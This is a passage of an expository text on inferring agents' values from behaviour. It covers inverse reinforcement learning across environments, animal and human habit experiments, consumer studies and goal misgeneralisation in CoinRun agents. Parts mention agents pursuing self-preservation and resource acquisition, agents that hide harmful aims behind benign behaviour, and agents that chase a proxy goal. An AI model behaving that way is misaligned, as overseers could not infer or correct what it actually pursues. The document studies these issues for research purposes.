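The figure of 0.8 rests on the assumption that someone who cares about certified coffee will also care about certified clothes. De Font-Reaulx gives a reason to expect this. He points out that people care about far more outcomes than they ever get to act on. He has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he does not want one there. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way. He infers this because a scorpion would threaten the cousin's health, which the cousin almost certainly values.

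Such an inference uses beliefs about causes to infer one value from another. De Font-Reaulx contrasts it with the statistical methods a music service uses to predict which bands a listener will enjoy. Those methods work when many people have made similar choices, but not for unprecedented outcomes, such as a new kind of catastrophe.

His account also shows when a value should have little effect on choices in a new domain. Suppose decent conditions for workers are worth 5 points to the agent, and it believes that a certificate raises the chance of decent conditions on coffee farms from 50 to 90 per cent. A coffee certificate is then worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. If the agent thinks that clothing certificates raise the chance only from 50 to 55 per cent, a clothing certificate is worth 0.25 points. At temperature 1, choosing between otherwise identical sellers, the agent would buy certified coffee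 88 per cent of the time and certified clothes 56 per cent of the time. It cares equally about both groups of workers, but an observer who didn't know its beliefs would probably conclude that it cared only about coffee farmers.

The argument is weaker for things people value for their own sake. No belief about causes connects a taste for jazz to a taste for anchovies, so an observer can't use one to predict the other.

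*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water, but it is not an agent because it would not change if someone widened the pipe.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it aims with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it aims right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it aims left, with probability 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese and one that always aims right from habit behave identically here. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has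 time to learn this, only the mouse that wants cheese will start aiming left.

Kenton and colleagues also describe how to tell what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The mouse cares where it ends up, so it would aim left if the ice made it slip three times in four. To test whether the position itself matters to the mouse, the experimenter makes cheese equally likely wherever the mouse stands. A mouse that wanted the position only for the cheese will then stop adjusting its aim when the ice changes. Similarly, an agent may want certified coffee only for the office's bonus. The manager could test this by paying the bonus on every order, certified or not.

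Kenton and colleagues prove that enough experiments of this kind reveal which variables an agent controls and which it cares about for their own sake. The proof assumes that the agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can alter every relevant part of the environment, which few observers can do outside a simulation.

### What two environments can determine

The mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning supports changing domains. In the coffee orders, certification and few clicks always occurred together, so we could infer only that their weights added up to 2.20. The work clothes orders separate the two. If we ignore the order of the list, an agent that chooses the certified seller 80 per cent of the time at temperature 1 has a weight on certification that exceeds its weight on few clicks by ln 4, or about 1.39. The sum and the difference together give weights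 of about 1.79 for certification and 0.41 for few clicks.

A second environment can also distinguish between complete reward functions that fit behaviour in the first equally well. The plain and shifted rewards both fitted the two-room agent's behaviour exactly, although the shifted reward gave 4.31 points for trying the door out of room 2 and made room 2 worth 5 points more than room 1.

Suppose the door now fails half the time in both directions, leaving the agent where it was, and the agent knows this. Under the plain reward, every room is still worth 0, so the agent has no preference between its actions in room 2 and still tries the door half the time. Under the shifted reward, the agent collects 4.31 points for each attempt, and a failed attempt leaves it in room 2, where it can try again. Solving its planning problem for the new environment shows that it should favour the door in room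 2, trying it 64 per cent of the time, but try it only 6 per cent of the time from room 1.

An observer with records from both environments can work backwards. She writes v for the state values when the door is reliable and w for the state values when it is faulty. The reward is the same in both environments, so the single-environment formula must give the same answer twice:

T ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state) = T ln π′(a|s) + w(s) − γ × (expected w of the next state).

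π is the policy with the reliable door, π′ is the policy with the faulty one, and each expectation uses the dynamics of its own environment. With two actions in each of two rooms, she has four equations for four unknown state values. If the agent's behaviour did not change, the two rooms have equal value in the solution, which gives the plain reward. If the agent now tries the door 64 per cent of the time from room 2 and 6 per cent from room 1, the value of room 2 is about 5 points higher than that of room 1, which gives the shifted reward.

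Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general, as long as the two environments differ enough that any change to the reward, apart from adding a constant, would affect the agent's behaviour in at least one of them. For an agent with five actions on a grid of 100 squares, the observer has 500 equations and 200 unknown state values. If no reward satisfies all the equations, she learns that the agent doesn't fit her model.

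### How different the environments must be

Cao and colleagues warn that the answer may be unstable when the observer estimates the policies from a limited record. In the two-room example, the agent's policy might stay the same, but in the new record it might happen to try the door out of room 2 in 51 per cent of cases instead of 50. If the door fails half the time, this error changes the estimated difference between the rooms by 0.2 to 0.3 points, depending on which equation the observer uses. If the door fails only 2 per cent of the time, the same error changes it by 10 to 12 points. The second pair of environments meets the condition in the theorem, but an observer would need an enormous record to make use of it.

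Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer can watch an agent in two environments and still infer the reverse of what it wants. In their example, the agent gets 1 point for each step it spends in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, it lands in state 0 three times in four whatever it does. In the second, it lands there about one time in four, and one of its actions changes that chance very slightly. Because the agent has almost no control over where it goes, it acts almost at random in both, and a reward of −1 for state 1 fits its behaviour nearly as well as the true reward. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, an agent following the negative reward would lose about 4.8 points of long-run true reward.

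Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are, instead of asking only whether they differ. In each environment, certain changes to the reward have no effect on behaviour. The observer stays uncertain about a change if it has almost no effect in either environment. The *principal angles* between the two sets of undetectable changes measure how closely the sets line up. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is undetectable everywhere, so the second angle, θ, is the one that counts. If the observed behaviour falls short of the best possible under the estimated reward by at most e in both environments, then the loss from using that reward in any other environment is at most

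e / (c × sin²(θ/2)),

where c is a constant that depends on the problem. Halving a small angle therefore makes the guarantee about four times weaker.

The constant can make the guarantee very weak. For the Boltzmann rule, with rewards no larger than 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, one factor in the bound is e²⁰, or nearly half a billion. This is a worst-case figure, and simulations gave more encouraging results. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour estimated a reward from agents crossing a grid under a north wind and an east wind, then used it under a south wind and in a windless grid with the controls switched around. The estimates became more accurate and transferred better as stronger winds made the two training environments less alike.

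They also prove that a reward estimated in one environment can be used in another that is similar enough. But this doesn't help much in telling a value from a habit, because a habit is also most likely to produce the same behaviour when the environment has changed only slightly.

### Choosing where to watch

An observer who can choose the environments may need very few of them. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person who does many tasks with the same background concerns, such as staying healthy and obeying the law. Each task also has its own known reward. The person acts on the sum of that reward and the background concerns, and the observer wants to infer the concerns.

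In their method, the person in any state can either stay or leave for a reference state worth 0. The observer adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and sees what the person does. If he stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the state is worth at least 0.5 to him, so the observer next tries a penalty of 0.75. If he leaves, the observer tries 0.25. When the background rewards lie between −1 and 1, the observer can find each one to within 0.01 in seven tasks. The number of tasks doesn't grow with the number of states, because the observer can search all of them at once.

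This efficiency depends on the person never making a mistake. If he left once by accident, the search would continue in the wrong half of the range and never return. The observer must also know exactly how much each bonus is worth to the person.

When someone else chooses the tasks, Amin and colleagues cannot guarantee that the observer will ever identify the background reward. They instead consider an assistant that proposes what to do in each task and receives a demonstration only after a serious mistake. Under their method, the number of serious mistakes grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features in the reward and ε is the tolerance. If the tasks are all alike, the assistant soon stops making mistakes but learns little about what the person wants. For example, a purchasing assistant could handle coffee orders perfectly for years without its owner's views on labour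 standards ever affecting a decision.

In practice, an observer usually has to choose from a limited set of environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give a method for this case in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer first watches the agent in each available environment in turn until she has a rough estimate of the reward. After that, she always picks the environment where she expects to learn the most about the parts of the reward she is least sure of.

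Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst loss from using the estimated reward in any environment on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the list. If the observer instead continues to watch each environment in turn, the guarantee is weaker for a long list, because she keeps returning to environments where she can learn nothing more. In an environment outside the list, some error may remain however many demonstrations she collects, because behaviour there may depend on part of the reward that made no difference in any environment she watched.

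They tested the method on simulated agents in 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals. The version without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the warm-up, which is the one their proof covers, caught up after about 60. The method often selected mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. The agent's aimless wandering there showed that it valued all the ordinary squares equally.

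The advantage depends on how the environments differ. When ten randomly generated environments all revealed the same things about the reward, choosing among them made no difference. When they varied unevenly, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations and tested the estimated reward in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was 0.126 for active choice without a warm-up, 0.136 with one, 0.196 for taking the environments in turn, and 0.244 for staying in one environment.

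### What the theorems assume about the planner

These results are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour cannot reveal the preferences of an agent whose rationality is unknown, because they rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses. Cao and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices, including its temperature. Amin and colleagues assume that the person always acts optimally.

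The inferred weights depend on the planner. If the agent's temperature is 2 when it buys clothes but 1 when it buys coffee, choosing the certified clothes seller 80 per cent of the time implies a difference of 2.77 between its two weights, not 1.39. The weights become 2.48 for certification and −0.29 for few clicks, so the agent would seem to dislike saving effort. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and also Villin and colleagues, extend their guarantees to agents that plan somewhat worse than assumed, though with more error. These extensions don't help with an agent that systematically chooses the opposite of what it wants.

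No change of domain can expose an agent that wants workers to suffer but always acts as a well-meaning agent would. It would choose certified clothes with probability 0.8, so four certified orders in five have the same likelihood, 0.082, as under the value explanation. If the manager thought this explanation a thousand times less probable than a concern for workers before the test, she should still think so afterwards. She gets a posterior of 0.71 for the value explanation only because her list of explanations leaves this one out.

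Assuming a known planner can also hide a habit. An agent in the two rooms might act only from habit and keep exactly the same policy when the door becomes faulty. The plain reward would fit its behaviour in both environments, so an observer using the method of Cao and colleagues would conclude that the agent gets more satisfaction from staying in room 1 than from leaving it. The equations would have a solution that is unique up to a constant, and the data would contain no sign that the agent isn't pursuing a reward at all. The observer could conclude that it acts from habit only if she had included that possibility from the start, as the manager did in her list of four explanations.

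### How something other than a value can pass the test

The green leaf is one cue that appears in both domains. The manager can control for it by putting the leaf beside the uncertified seller and describing the certificate in words. An agent that follows the leaf would then choose the certified seller perhaps 20 per cent of the time, so four certified orders in five would favour a value over a habit by 64 to 1. But she can only control for the cues she thinks of, and a familiar colour, a seller's name or a phrase in the product description could have the same effect as the leaf.

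Some goals pass the test because they are useful almost everywhere. Kenton and colleagues mention acquiring resources and self-preservation as goals that agents with very different aims may share. A purchasing agent that saves money on coffee, clothes and furniture may care about thrift, or it may want a large year-end balance to spend on something else. Adding more domains where money is useful will not separate these explanations. The manager would have to make savings useless for later spending, perhaps by announcing that the office will reclaim any unspent money, and see whether the agent still looks for bargains.

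An agent's behaviour may also change because someone else has adapted it. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat does not adjust if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, where the training process can adapt to a new environment but the finished program usually can't, because its policy no longer changes. If a supplier retrains the purchasing program on clothing orders before the test, its certified purchases may show what the supplier wanted rather than what the program would have done by itself.

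### How an agent with a value can fail it

An agent can't adapt to a change it hasn't noticed. Kenton and colleagues require that the mouse learn about the cheese's new position, for instance through repeated trials, before the experimenter draws any conclusion from its choices. The purchasing agent would also need time to find out who holds a certificate on the new website. But the longer the manager waits, the more opportunity the agent has to form a new habit there.

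An agent may also misread a label or not know how to use the website, and the manager can include this possibility in her calculation. Suppose the agent had placed only one clothing order in five with the certified seller. Under her original assumptions and equal priors, the probability that it cares about workers would fall from 0.25 to less than 0.01. Now suppose she thinks there is an even chance that an agent that cares about workers cannot read the certificate on this website, and would then choose the certified seller only 20 per cent of the time. The probability then falls only to 0.18. She should find out whether the agent can recognise a certificate before drawing a strong conclusion from its failure to choose one.

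Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may be unable to predict its choices in a new domain, because she doesn't know what it believes about that domain. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much can remain unknown. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the results of its actions in the original environment and always chooses what it expects to be best. They also assume that the observer can see the outcomes the agent cares about.

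In one example, a program whose goal is for patients to recover chooses between two treatments. In the original population, 40 per cent of patients had a certain level of blood pressure. Among them, everyone given treatment 1 recovered, as did half of those given treatment 0. The program then has to treat patients after another drug has brought their blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen what happens when the drug changes the blood pressure of the other 60 per cent, so treatment 1 may not be the better choice for the new patients, even though it looks like the obvious one.

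The program may believe that all of those patients would recover with treatment 0 and none with treatment 1. It would then expect recovery rates of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1. Or it may believe the opposite and expect 0.2 for treatment 0 and 1 for treatment 1. Both beliefs fit everything it has done and seen, so the rate it expects for treatment 1 could be anywhere from 0.4 lower to 0.8 higher than the rate it expects for treatment 0. If more than two thirds of the original patients had had that blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, the observer could have been certain that the program would choose treatment 1.

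Watching the agent in further domains can narrow this range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any decision if the agent knows only that something about the new domain has changed and she doesn't know how it interprets the change. The same is true if she has no information about how the outcome she measures relates to the one the agent cares about. If she knows that at least 90 per cent of the recoveries she records also count as recoveries for the program, she can conclude that the gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least −0.64.

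The manager therefore needs a clothing website that differs from the coffee website in its cues, clicks and layout, but where certificates mean the same thing. If the agent doesn't know whether clothing certificates are honest, its clothing orders will be little evidence of how much it cares about workers.

Some values apply to only one domain. A person who grew up on a coffee farm, for example, might care about coffee growers but give little thought to garment workers. A new setting may also change which of an agent's concerns affect its choices. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates a person's underlying commitments from the process that turns them into answers, because how a question is asked can change which considerations people notice and how heavily they weigh them. People's commitments can also change through learning, persuasion or deliberation.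 An agent that ignores certificates when it buys clothes may therefore still value them when it buys coffee. To find out, the manager would have to return to the coffee website and move the certificate from A to B.

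## Tests on people and animals whose circumstances change

Moving the certificate from A to B would change what an order from A achieves without changing the website. Psychologists have run this kind of test on animals since the early 1980s and call it *outcome devaluation*. They train an animal to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless to the animal, and then see whether it still does what it learned.

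In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then made one group ill after it ate the food it had worked for, and a control group ill after it ate the free food, so that each group developed an aversion to one food. When the rats returned to the lever, it no longer delivered anything. In both experiments, the rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

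The lever has to stop delivering food during the test. Otherwise a rat could learn during the test that pressing now brings food it dislikes, and even a habit would weaken. Without food, a rat can adjust to the devaluation only by combining its earlier knowledge that pressing brings this food with its current dislike of it. In the repetition model, devaluing the food doesn't affect habit strength, so a rat that presses as much as before is behaving as the model predicts for a habit.

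In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed the lever less after the food was devalued, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as often as rats whose food was still good. This is the classic evidence that repetition turns a purposeful action into a habit. That interpretation assumes the rats originally pressed for the food. A rat that had come to enjoy pressing the lever would also continue, and its pressing would then reflect a value other than the food.

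### Overtraining in people

The effect has been hard to produce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant. The first group pressed less for that snack afterwards, while the second carried on. Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, made five attempts to show that longer training has this effect, two of them with Tricomi's task:

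| People | Action | Shorter training | Longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Disconnecting one wrist from the shocks |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removing one earpiece |
| 43 | Press a key to win coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Announcing that some coins now cost points |
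| 64 | Press a key for sweets or corn chips | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | Eating one snack until full |
| 51 | Press a key for sweets or popcorn | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | Eating one snack until full |

None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. In the shock experiment, responses to the harmless signal fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the signal that still meant a shock. The noise experiment came closest to showing a difference between the training groups (p = 0.062), but the people with the most training were, if anything, more flexible than those with a moderate amount. In the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training made no difference as if it did.

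These results do not show that people lack habits. Participants in the two snack experiments still pressed somewhat for food they no longer wanted, as they would from habit, but longer training did not increase this. The training may have been too short, since de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. They also cite evidence that rats given a choice between two responses during training remain goal-directed even when the training is long. The purchasing agent always has a choice of suppliers, so even a long run of orders from A may be less habitual than it looks.

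The test also cannot distinguish a strong habit from poor planning, as de Wit and colleagues acknowledge, because either can make a person continue to respond. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, may fail the test because their goal-directed control is too weak to override ordinary habits.

Two later groups, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. Most of their participants barely adjusted their responses after eating their fill, whether they had trained for one day or three. Pool and Gera drew the opposite conclusion from this failure, suggesting that the task creates habits so quickly that two more days of training add nothing.

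*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) proposes the explanation that many of these people still wanted the food. They did not have to eat what they won, and they could have been collecting snacks for later. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on 107 students with money as the reward. After training, they announced that one of the two prizes, gold bars or diamonds, would now reduce the student's earnings.

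Training again made no significant difference, but this time most people adjusted. A statistical method put 71 of the 107 students in a group that responded strongly to the change (31 of the 55 with one day of training and 40 of the 52 with three days). If one day of training created habits, the three-day group should not have been the more flexible one. The students who adjusted least tended to give the devalued prize higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.32 between how well the devaluation had worked and how much behaviour changed. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found weaker correlations of the same kind in Pool's data (0.20) and Gera's (0.28). These correlations leave most of the differences between people unexplained, and the researchers had not planned the analyses in advance. The correlations still show that an observer should check whether the outcome has lost its value for each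 individual before calling that individual's persistence a habit.

Other methods have given mixed results. One test reverses the link between action and reward, so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test did not reveal the expected habits either. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* reports that repetition made people describe their responses as more automatic but did not make those responses less sensitive to a change in the outcome's value. It adds that the effect does not always replicate even in rats.

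*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports the main recent success, using a mobile game that people trained on during their daily lives. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, but the most engaged players, who had more practice and earned more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. The number of times someone has done something is therefore a poor guide to whether it has become a habit.

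### Stale popcorn

Researchers can also study habits that people already have. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, gave free popcorn to 98 people at a campus cinema and 60 in a nearby meeting room, randomly assigning each person popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. The cinema group watched 15 minutes of film trailers and the other group watched music videos, in equally dim light. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after, and asked participants how often they ate popcorn at the cinema and how much they liked the popcorn they had been given.

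Everyone liked the stale popcorn less, including people with a strong popcorn habit. The table shows how much less of the box they ate when the popcorn was stale, in percentage points:

| Habit of eating popcorn at the cinema | Difference in the cinema | Difference in the meeting room |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 |
| Strong | 10 | 23 |

In the cinema, people with a strong habit ate about 63 per cent of the box, and the 10-point difference between fresh and stale popcorn was not statistically significant. In the meeting room, people with a strong habit ate much less of the stale popcorn. The experiment changed both the setting and the value of the outcome, which makes it more informative than changing either alone. If the researchers had served only fresh popcorn in the meeting room, people with a strong habit might have eaten it because they liked it or because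 the box had become a cue.

The evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. The standard error of the 10-point difference is about 7, so the true difference in the cinema could be anywhere from 23 points less stale popcorn to 4 points more. Among people with strong habits, the effect of staleness differs between the two rooms by 13 points, with a standard error of about 10. The case for an effect of context therefore depends on the pattern across all levels of habit, which just reached significance (p = 0.043). The researchers also recruited the two groups in different ways instead of assigning people to a room at random.

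In a second experiment, everyone ate in the cinema and only the hand they used varied. Neal and colleagues gave 89 people a box with a handle that kept one hand occupied. People with a strong habit who ate with their usual hand ate slightly, but not significantly, more of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. Those who had to use the other hand ate 13 points less of the stale popcorn, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). The overall pattern was significant before the researchers adjusted for how much people liked the popcorn but not after (p = 0.13), perhaps because the sample was small. If the result holds, disrupting the movement can expose a habit even when every cue in the surroundings remains. The office manager could try something similar by rearranging the order form while keeping the suppliers, prices and certificates the same.

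### Students and commuters who move

Moving house is a natural experiment that changes many cues at once. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, followed 115 students who transferred to a university in Texas. A month before and a month after the transfer, the students reported how often they exercised, read a newspaper and watched television, where and with whom they did each activity, and what they intended to do.

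Strong habits survived the transfer only when the relevant circumstances stayed the same. For example, students who had always read the newspaper with other people kept reading it if they still had company. When circumstances changed, habits weakened, and in some cases the students' current intentions began to predict their behaviour. For activities that had never been habitual, intentions predicted behaviour whether or not circumstances had changed. The students' intentions also shifted with the move, but Wood and colleagues report that this alone could not explain the disrupted habits.

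The distinction between habit and value predicts this pattern, but a transfer also changes what is convenient. A student who stops exercising may no longer see the gym on her way to class, which used to prompt her to exercise, or the new gym may be a long bus ride away. The study can't fully separate these explanations, because the changes weren't randomly assigned and the students reported their own behaviour. Another 47 students completed only the first questionnaire, and their habits may have changed differently.

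In 2008, Bas Verplanken and colleagues tested whether people also act more on their values after moving house. They surveyed about 430 university employees about their commuting and their concern for the environment. Employees with more environmental concern drove to work less often if they had recently moved, but concern made little difference among those who had not.

The recent movers' behaviour suggests that some settled commuters do care about the environment but go on driving because they have always driven. An observer who studied only the settled commuters might have concluded that their concern was just talk. Habits can be mistaken for values, but they can also hide them. So if the purchasing agent ignored certificates on a website it had used for years, that would be weaker evidence of indifference than ignoring them on its first visit to a new one.

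The survey compared different people at one time rather than following the same people through a move. A person who cares about the environment may choose a home within walking distance of work, in which case she may drive little because of where she chose to live more than because the move broke a habit. Her low car use would still be evidence of a value, since she chose a home that suited it. But it would not show that moving an otherwise similar driver to a random address would make him act on his environmental concerns.

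### Brands that migrants go on buying

Consumers who move between regions provide a much larger test, because the popularity of brands varies across the United States. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012), Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow combined the shopping records of about 38,000 households with a survey of where their members had lived. For the two leading brands in each of 238 types of packaged goods, they compared migrants' purchases with those of people who had stayed in the old state and people who had always lived in the new one.

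About 60 per cent of the gap between the two states closed as soon as people moved. Half of the remaining 40 per cent was still there after 20 years, and some of it was still detectable after 50.

Suppose coffee brand A accounts for 70 per cent of purchases in one state and 40 per cent in another. Someone who moves from the first state to the second would immediately go from buying A 70 per cent of the time to buying it about 52 per cent of the time. More than 20 years later, she would still buy A about 46 per cent of the time, 6 percentage points more than her new neighbours.

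The immediate change probably reflects prices, advertising and what the shops stock, since these differ from the first day and tastes are unlikely to change overnight. An observer who saw the shopper only in her old state and attributed the whole difference to her liking for A would have been wrong about more than half of it. The slow change must come from something she brought with her, which could be a taste or a habit.

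A tendency to repeat the last purchase can't explain it. If shoppers repeat their last purchase 82 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, someone who last bought A is 64 points more likely to buy A next than someone who last bought B. After ten purchases, the difference shrinks to about 1 point. A household that buys coffee every month would therefore lose almost all trace of its old state within a year.

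A habit that builds up over many years could last long enough. Suppose 60 per cent of a shopper's behaviour depends on current circumstances and 40 per cent on a habit strength that follows the update rule of the repetition model. When she moves, only the first part changes immediately, and each further purchase of the old brand renews the habit. If she buys coffee once a month, the remaining gap takes 20 years to halve when the learning rate is about 0.005, one twentieth of the rate used earlier for the purchasing agent. At that rate, a single purchase would barely affect the habit, but the effects of many purchases since childhood would add up.

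A taste that people acquire young and lose slowly would produce the same curve. Bronnenberg and colleagues model the effect as a stock of *brand capital*, which past purchases build up and which decays over time. The model describes how long past purchases matter, but it fits both a habit of reaching for a familiar packet and a real liking for the coffee inside. A move between states doesn't separate these explanations the way a meeting room did for popcorn, because the packet that cues the habit looks the same in both places.

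Outcome devaluation could help tell values from habits. If the manufacturer of A switched to worse beans, a shopper who bought it for its flavour should stop once she had tasted the change, while one who bought it from habit should continue for longer. Another test is whether shoppers look for A elsewhere when a shop stops selling it, since those who value the coffee have a reason to. Neither test would be conclusive, because a shopper may also like A for its associations with home, whatever it tastes like. The purchase records show that preferences can last for decades, but they don't show that those preferences reflect values.

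### Attitudes to risk in different domains

Economists often treat risk aversion as a single trait that should affect all of a person's financial decisions. In the standard theory, losing $500 hurts the same whether the money goes on a car or a roof. A person's choice of car insurance should therefore help predict her choice of home insurance.

Levon Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Joshua Teitelbaum tested this in *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?* (2011). They studied 702 American households that had each chosen three *deductibles*, two for car insurance and one for home insurance. A deductible is the amount a customer pays towards a claim before the insurer pays the rest. Because a lower deductible costs more, each choice implies a range for how much the household dislikes risk. For example, a household with a 5 per cent chance of making a claim might pay $30 a year to lower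 its deductible from $500 to $250. This saves it only 0.05 × 250 = $12.50 a year on average, so paying the extra $17.50 suggests that it is averse to risk.

If a household has one attitude to risk, the three ranges should overlap. They overlapped for only about a quarter of the households. Many appeared more risk-averse when insuring their homes than when insuring their cars.

This result depends on households knowing how likely they are to make a claim. If the household in the example believes its chance of a claim is 12 per cent, it expects to save 0.12 × 250 = $30, so it would pay for the lower deductible even if it were indifferent to risk. A household that overestimates the danger of a burst pipe but judges its driving risk correctly could have the same attitude to risk in both domains and still fail the test. The data are inconsistent with the combination of stable preferences, accurate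 beliefs and the standard choice rule, but do not show which of the three is wrong.

Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues used a less demanding test in *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012). They examined how almost 13,000 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa chose five kinds of insurance (health, prescription drugs, dental, and short- and long-term disability) and invested their retirement savings. They tested whether people who took more risk than their colleagues in one domain also did so in the others, without requiring the same level of risk aversion in each. Employees could therefore pass even if they misjudged every probability, as long as they all misjudged them in about the same way.

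Employees who chose more cover than their colleagues in one kind of insurance tended to do so in the others, and their choices in one kind predicted their choices in another better than detailed demographic information did. The link between insurance and investment choices was much weaker, although it seemed stronger among more financially sophisticated employees. Einav and colleagues estimated that at most 30 per cent of the employees made choices consistent with a single attitude to risk in all six domains.

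Not all of the agreement between the insurance choices is evidence of a shared attitude to risk. An employee who always ticks the most generous option on a benefits form would also look consistent, and that habit would not carry over to investment funds, which are not listed from basic to generous. Even so, the results suggest that a preference can be real and persistent but influence some domains much more than others.

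Habit probably doesn't explain most of the inconsistency. People choose a deductible or a pension fund too rarely to form a habit of choosing a particular option, although many may keep an old choice to avoid the trouble of switching. False beliefs, a poor understanding of investments and concerns specific to one domain are more plausible explanations, and each can make a value fail to transfer between domains. An observer who treated every failed transfer as proof of habit would have to conclude that most of Alcoa's employees had separate routines and no attitude to risk.

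The office manager should therefore give a failed transfer less weight than a successful one. Suppose half of all agents that value labour standards would fail to choose a certified seller in a new domain, as would nine in ten agents that bought certified coffee out of habit. If she starts by thinking a value and a habit equally likely, a failure raises the probability of habit only from 50 to 64 per cent. A success raises the probability that the agent holds the value to 83 per cent, because few agents acting from habit would choose the certified seller.

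## Tests on game-playing agents placed in new environments

Researchers who train a program to play a game decide what earns points, and they can store every episode it plays. When they infer a preference from the program's behaviour in a new environment, they can compare it with what they rewarded. They can also train a second copy with one detail changed. Researchers who study people have no full record of what shaped Alcoa employees' attitudes to risk or a migrant's taste in coffee, and they can't repeat a commuter's history with one detail changed.

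These programs learn by *reinforcement learning*. A program starts out acting almost at random, and training adjusts its policy so that actions that led to more points become more likely. In the experiments below, the researchers then stop training and test the finished policy.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of points. A program that always gets the coin may have learned to seek coins or to run to the right, since both earn the maximum score.

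Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with a coin at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, the trained agent still got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, so the trained agent probably got most of those coins because they lay in its path.

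Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agents were heading for the wall where the coin had always been. Agents reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time, so "move right" describes their behaviour better than "go to the wall".

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares the problem to the experimental unidentifiability that Amin and Singh described, because training rewards can't favour one of two goals that earn the same score. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

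That figure does not hold for every game. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, which is in the top corner of the maze 999 times in 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points per maze on average, so training does little to correct it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that in two of their three maze games, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels separated it from the right one. In the third game, 1 per cent was enough. They had more success with a program that selects the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, but in one game, a version that had to estimate that score did worse than standard training. An agent can therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its training record includes situations that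 separate that goal from the right one.

### Mazes with coloured shapes

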